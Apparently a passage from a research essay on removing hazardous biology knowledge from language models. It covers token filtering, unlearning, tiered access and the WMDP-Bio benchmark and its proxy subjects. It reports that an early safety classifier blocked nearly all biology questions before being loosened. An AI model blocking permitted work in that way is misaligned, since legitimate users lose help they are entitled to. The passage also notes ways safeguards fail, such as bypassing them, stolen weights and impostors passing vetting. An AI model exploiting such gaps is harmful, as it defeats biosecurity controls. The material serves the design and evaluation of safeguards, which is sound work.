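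The model's score fell by 23 points in biology and only 8 in virology, although biology is further from the hazard. The original model had answered nearly 90 per cent of the biology questions correctly, so almost every refusal there replaced a right answer. The paper's headline result, that the model kept 93 per cent of its MMLU performance, hides this loss because it averages biology and virology with general knowledge and comes from the main test format. The improvement in general knowledge is probably due to multiple-choice practice during the extra training.

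Lee and colleagues also asked for written answers. The model answered 29.5 per cent of virology questions correctly, down from 34.3 per cent, and refused 30.1 per cent. A model treated with an unlearning method almost never refused the hazardous questions and mostly answered them incorrectly. At least one of three language-model judges found potentially usable hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its responses, compared with 6.9 per cent for Token Inoculation. A model that scores low on a test of hazardous knowledge can therefore still give answers that are wrong but dangerous.

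Some evidence supports the claim that knowledge makes refusals more precise. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing benign ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After refusal training, their models with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. But those models only had to distinguish medicine from everything else. They struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. A model may therefore need little knowledge to refuse all questions about a field, but much more to refuse only the hazardous ones.

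Token Inoculation protects only models whose weights stay private, because anyone with the weights could insert the marker in the right place. When users typed the marker into a question, they gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often.

### Gaps that smaller units leave

Filtering smaller units of text helps when hazardous and benign passages appear side by side, but much less when the same sentence is useful for both hazardous and benign work. Suppose a dangerous project has five steps, and a filter removes every passage that describes the fourth step as part of the project. An unrelated paper may still contain a sentence describing that step as a routine part of harmless work. As with benign papers that become hazardous when combined, a labeller would have no reason to mark the sentence, even though it supplies the missing step.

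A passage filter also leaves the 4,800 words that surrounded the hazardous passage in the invented paper. Those words may include the purpose and result of the missing work, and a capable model might use them to infer some of what the filter removed. A document filter would have discarded these clues along with the benign knowledge. A finer filter therefore loses less benign knowledge, but the text it keeps may make it less effective at removing hazardous knowledge.

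Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier flags tokens that contain medical knowledge, whereas a developer wants to remove the tokens that improve the model's medical ability. Some of those tokens may not look medical. They also warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

Removable parameters have the same problems, because the general part of the model still learns from benign text and can draw inferences from it.

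Finer labels are also more dangerous if they leak. An attacker with a list of hazardous papers would still have a lot of reading to do, but passage labels would point to the important sentences.

### Separating users instead of knowledge

A developer can instead keep the knowledge in one model and restrict who may use that knowledge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model, released on 9 November. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

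The safeguards seem to reduce performance on general scientific work only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The gap would probably be much larger on a test of virology alone. The company reports a protein-design score for Mythos but not for Fable.

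This approach filters users' requests instead of training text, but hazardous and beneficial biology are hard to separate there too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Fable initially blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules and cut these interventions by about 85 per cent, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

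Anthropic says it started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It also says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content. The 85 per cent figure covers all blocked biology requests, so it cannot be used to calculate how many harmful requests the classifier now misses.

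Still, a developer can correct a request classifier far more easily than a training filter. Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained the classifier in several weeks without retraining the main model. A developer can also check who is making a request and why.

The main weakness is that both versions contain the hazardous knowledge. Someone who bypassed Fable's safeguards or stole the model's weights could use that knowledge, and an impostor might pass the checks for access to Mythos. Vetted users also give up some privacy, because by default Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring.

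With modular pretraining, a developer could reduce the first risk by giving the public a version of the model without the virology module and vetted researchers a version with it. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of modules. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

With either form of access control, a developer could restrict all of virology to vetted users, much as O'Brien suggested for filtered models. Students, doctors and small laboratories that need benign virology would lose access to it if they had not joined the programme or could not qualify for it.

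## Choosing a harmless subject to stand in for hazardous biology

Researchers have tested most of these removal methods on proxy subjects instead of hazardous biology. A good result on a proxy is informative only if the proxy is about as hard to separate from neighbouring subjects as hazardous biology is.

Researchers usually use a proxy for safety and openness, since they could not publish a test made of real hazards. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave both reasons for creating a public proxy. At the time, developers' own tests were often private and covered only a few kinds of misuse.

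Another reason to use a harmless subject is that small models contain too little knowledge of hazardous biology for anyone to measure its removal. Rathi and Radford, who wrote *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead. Even that was difficult to measure, because models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text. They switched to a collection of educational web pages.

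Results from Li and colleagues show how much the choice of subject can matter. Besides WMDP, they released three harmless tests based on MMLU, each with a subject to forget and a neighbouring subject to keep. They used the same unlearning method and the same 7-billion-parameter model in all three. The table, calculated from their published accuracies, shows how much of its above-chance score the model lost.

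| Subject to forget | Score lost | Neighbouring subject to keep | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | All | Mathematics | 11% |
| Economics | 89% | Econometrics | 43% |
| Law | All | Jurisprudence | 84% |

The method appears to spare neighbouring knowledge when tested only on physics, but not when tested only on law. The mathematics figure is the least reliable, because the model's initial score there was only 35 per cent and had little room to fall. The economics result shows that an average can hide a large loss. The model lost nearly half of what it knew about econometrics, but its score on the whole of MMLU fell by only 2.5 points.

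### The questions and papers behind WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version had 1,520 biology questions. The current release has 1,273, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

The questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology, past biological weapons and terrorism, the genetic engineering of viruses, research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and ways dangerous agents might become easier to obtain. Of the original questions, 345 (23 per cent) were about viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits of this research but judge that the general public has little need for detailed information about it.

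Academics and technical consultants described how a language model might help an attacker, then wrote multiple-choice questions based on those scenarios. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive, and the team dropped those that were. The team also checked the benchmark against US export controls, with advice from lawyers.

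The team divided biological knowledge into three levels of hazard: general biology, expert-level virology and bioweapons. WMDP-Bio covers expert-level virology, on the theory that a model without this knowledge would also lack much of what it needs for bioweapons. A filter that does well on WMDP-Bio has therefore removed some expert-level virology by design.

To check whether the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones of the same type, Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning, which is fairly good evidence that they can. But a score on 122 questions is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and both sets came from the same writing process. The agreement is much weaker evidence about practical tasks.

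Two collections of PubMed papers accompany the questions. The forget set contains 24,453 papers that the question writers used as sources, and researchers must register to download it. The retain set contains 66,360 papers on general biology, excluding the forget papers and any others that matched keywords for the WMDP-Bio topics.

### Weaknesses of WMDP-Bio

The answers to many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and the three language models that *Deep Ignorance* tested without the questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent.

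Guessable questions do not necessarily make a filter look better. One of the two main *Deep Ignorance* filters removed 42 per cent of the above-chance score on the full test and 51 per cent without the most guessable questions. The other filter removed 46 and 47 per cent, respectively.

A more serious weakness is that WMDP-Bio tests only factual recall. Li and colleagues concede that it may miss hazards that appear only when a model works through a whole task. They also suspect that it rewards memorisation, because many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

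High scores have not always translated into practical help. GPT-4 answered 82 per cent of the biology questions correctly in 2024, but Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at laboratory work. The trial did find signs of help on some steps, and it could easily have missed a real effect because so many participants in both groups failed to finish. Newer models may also be more useful.

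The forget papers may not contain all the knowledge that the questions test. *SHRED* (2026) reports that 92.9 per cent of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio share at least one longer word with the forget papers. Such a match is easy to find in a collection of 24,000 papers, and closer inspection showed that many of the matches were coincidental. If a model can learn the answers elsewhere, removing the forget papers will lower its score less than expected, even if the removal works perfectly.

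The forget papers are mostly about viruses and other pathogens, while the retain papers cover biology in general, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject rather than the hazard. Forget papers make up 27 per cent of the combined collection, probably far more than the hazardous share of any real archive. Nearly all the texts are scientific papers, whereas web data also includes news and lecture notes. *Deep Ignorance* partly corrected for this by having a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams.

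Still, separating the two sets is not trivial. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list was tested on texts drawn mainly from them, 43 per cent of which were proxy knowledge. It had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 58 per cent, so it must have flagged about 53 per cent of the benign texts. If only 1 per cent of the texts were proxy knowledge, the same error rates would give a precision under 2 per cent. A trained classifier should do much better, but measuring its precision properly would require a retain set of benign papers on the same pathogens.

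### Overlap between forget and retain sets

The first unlearning results on WMDP-Bio, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues used a method called CUT, which pushes a model's internal states on hazardous text towards those of a novice. It reduced a 34-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, and its score on MMLU's introductory virology questions from 56.6 to 27.7 per cent. The model therefore lost 88 per cent of its above-chance score on WMDP-Bio and 91 per cent on virology. A 7-billion-parameter model's virology score fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, which is below chance.

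The larger model's college biology score fell by only 6 points and its overall MMLU score by 4, so the average again understated the loss in the subject closest to the target. The choice of retain text may have contributed to this loss. The team had collected the general biology papers to use as retain text, but found that CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. They recommended that future methods use the biology papers.

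In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that WMDP and other unlearning benchmarks exaggerate success because their forget and retain sets have so little in common. They give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, a question that could belong in either set because the medicine is made from a toxin that could also serve as a weapon.

One test created overlap by joining a forget question and a retain question into one prompt, and another by replacing wrong options in ordinary questions with terms common in the forget texts. Existing unlearning methods did much worse on these tests than on the original benchmarks, and some made models answer incorrectly just because one of those terms appeared among the options.

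This is good evidence that the original benchmarks were too easy, but the new tests are only partly realistic. The retain questions for WMDP came from seven college subjects, including astronomy and sociology, so many of the joined prompts combine two unrelated topics. A method could pass by ignoring the first question and still fail to separate hazardous from benign virology.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a more direct measurement. For each paper in its forget set, it uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, to find the closest match among questions about unrelated papers in the retain set. The closest matches had an average similarity of about 0.53, and none reached 0.8, the chosen threshold for significant overlap. The paper presents this as a good result because the retain set doesn't accidentally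 repeat the forget set. In a proxy for hazardous biology, low similarity might instead indicate that the test is too easy.

Retain sets far from the hazardous subject are still common. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses all of MMLU as the knowledge to keep when unlearning WMDP. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* looks separately at college biology, which is closer to the target but is not virology.

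In an experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, more entangled models lost more of their other knowledge, which is a strong reason to expect such choices to matter. The loss was greatest in subjects close to biology. Overlap with biology may not explain all of this, because the unlearning methods received examples of the distant subjects to preserve but none of medicine, chemistry or earth science.

### Other proxies in use

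Rathi and Radford's task of separating medicine from biology is probably the most realistic of the other common proxies. The two subjects share many concepts and much vocabulary, and medical exams provide ready-made tests. But medicine is a huge field with plenty of clearly labelled text. Rathi and Radford warn that a language model may lack suitable features for labelling tokens in more difficult subjects.

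The medical test passages also came from PubMed and the biology passages from bioRxiv, so differences in style could account for part of the apparent separation. A language model removed documents that belonged in the other group, but this would not have removed these differences.

Shilov and colleagues used biology as the subject to remove and the rest of Wikipedia as the text to retain, to test their method with the labelling errors of a real topic classifier. They score neighbouring subjects separately, which makes this a much better proxy than one that reports only an average. However, most of the retained text is about distant subjects such as history and culture. They also think biology probably makes up a larger share of this text than dangerous material does of real training data. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured how well the models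 predicted text instead of how well they answered questions.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish. This gave them a correct language label for every story, so they could introduce an exact number of labelling errors and trace the effects. The two languages suit that purpose, but they are a poor guide to how much useful knowledge a filter would destroy. Spanish has many words that English lacks, and it made up about 60 per cent of the training text. The stories were also the same in both languages, so a model that lost Spanish would still have their content in English.

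### Matching a proxy to hazardous biology

The researchers behind these proxies chose them mainly for convenience or experimental control. Someone who wants to predict the cost of filtering hazardous biology should measure overlap before choosing:

1. Calculate the overlap scores for hazardous biology and the benign research around it. Vetted researchers would do this under restricted access and publish only the summary figures.
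2. Calculate the same scores for each candidate pair, with the same kinds of text, links and classifier.
3. Choose the pair whose scores are closest to the real ones.

All the figures in the following example are invented, including those for pairs that researchers have used.

| Pair | Cross-link share | Precision at 95% recall | Base rate | Benign papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology against benign biology | 40% | 32% | 1% | 2.0% |
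| Coral biology against marine biology | 45% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Medicine against biology | 30% | 85% | 20% | 4.2% |
| One language against another | 2% | 99% | 50% | 1.0% |

Coral biology is the best match because, of the candidates, it is closest to hazardous biology in cross-link share, precision and base rate.

Medicine looks far easier to separate because of its high precision, but that comes from its base rate. The last column of the table, the false-positive rate, removes this effect:

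false-positive rate = recall × base rate × (1 − precision) ÷ [precision × (1 − base rate)]

For medicine, this is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.15 ÷ (0.85 × 0.80), or 4.2 per cent. The classifier is therefore about twice as likely to wrongly flag a benign paper for medicine as for hazardous biology.

A researcher who relied on the medical proxy would expect the filter to remove about one benign paper for every six papers it removed correctly. With hazardous biology, the filter would remove about two benign papers for every hazardous one, 12 times the expected rate.

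Randomly discarding medical papers until they make up 1 per cent of the archive would not solve the problem, because it would inflate the share of their links that go to biology. Suppose each medical paper has 14 links to other medical papers and 6 to biology papers. Only about 4 per cent of the medical papers would remain, and each of those would keep on average fewer than one of its medical links but all 6 of its biology links. The share of links going to biology would rise from 30 to about 91 per cent. A naturally small field with its own literature avoids this distortion.

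The proxy's labels should also be about as reliable as the hazard labels. Marine biologists could probably agree on which papers concern coral, whereas biosecurity experts often disagree about which papers are hazardous. Researchers could make the proxy more realistic by deliberately mislabelling some papers. These should mostly be papers near the boundary between the two subjects, because real labelling errors are likely to cluster there.

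Researchers with access to both WMDP-Bio collections could apply the same procedure to them. Their subject is close to hazardous biology, which is an advantage but does not guarantee a similar degree of overlap.

### What the overlap scores miss

Two pairs with the same score can differ in how much a model can infer from the retained texts. A model trained on marine biology might work out roughly how corals respond to warmer water, but it could hardly guess the name of a particular species. Similarly, even a large amount of English text would teach a model little Spanish vocabulary.

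Researchers can test whether a model can infer facts about coral from other texts by training one model on the full set of texts and another on the same set without the coral texts. If the second model scores half as far above chance as the first on coral questions, about half of the measured knowledge was available from the other texts. Vetted researchers could run the same comparison for hazardous biology, using private questions and models of several sizes.

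The scores also do not distinguish factual knowledge from practical skill. Rathi and Radford complain that existing tests either require abilities found only in large models or focus on knowledge instead of capabilities. A coral proxy could test both knowledge and skill, with factual questions alongside tasks such as planning a reef restoration or diagnosing why aquarium corals are dying.

A proxy that suits one removal method may also mislead about another. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models more easily recalled facts that had many connections to other facts. These well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive one unlearning method, but they were the least likely to survive another, in all eight combinations of subject and model. The study measured connections between facts, not overlap between forget and retain sets, but it suggests that the effect of entanglement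 depends partly on the method.

### Testing on an easier and a harder proxy

No proxy will match hazardous biology in every respect, so researchers should test each method on two proxies, one slightly easier to separate and one slightly harder. In the invented example, coral biology is the harder one because it has a higher cross-link share and a higher false-positive rate than hazardous biology. Medicine would not work as the easier one because its cross-link share is lower but its false-positive rate is higher. Two languages are so easy to separate that they would set almost no useful limit.

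Volcano monitoring against the rest of geology might be a better choice if it had a cross-link share of 30 per cent, a precision of 45 per cent and a base rate of 1 per cent. Its false-positive rate would then be about 1.2 per cent.

Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of the target ability in both tests, and the model loses 2 per cent of its ability in geology and 6 per cent in marine biology. The loss of benign biology would probably be between 2 and 6 per cent, if the proxies also resemble hazardous biology in how much a model can infer and in their mix of facts and practical skills. If the losses were 2 and 40 per cent, the range would be too wide to guide a decision, and researchers would need closer proxies or a restricted test on hazardous biology itself.
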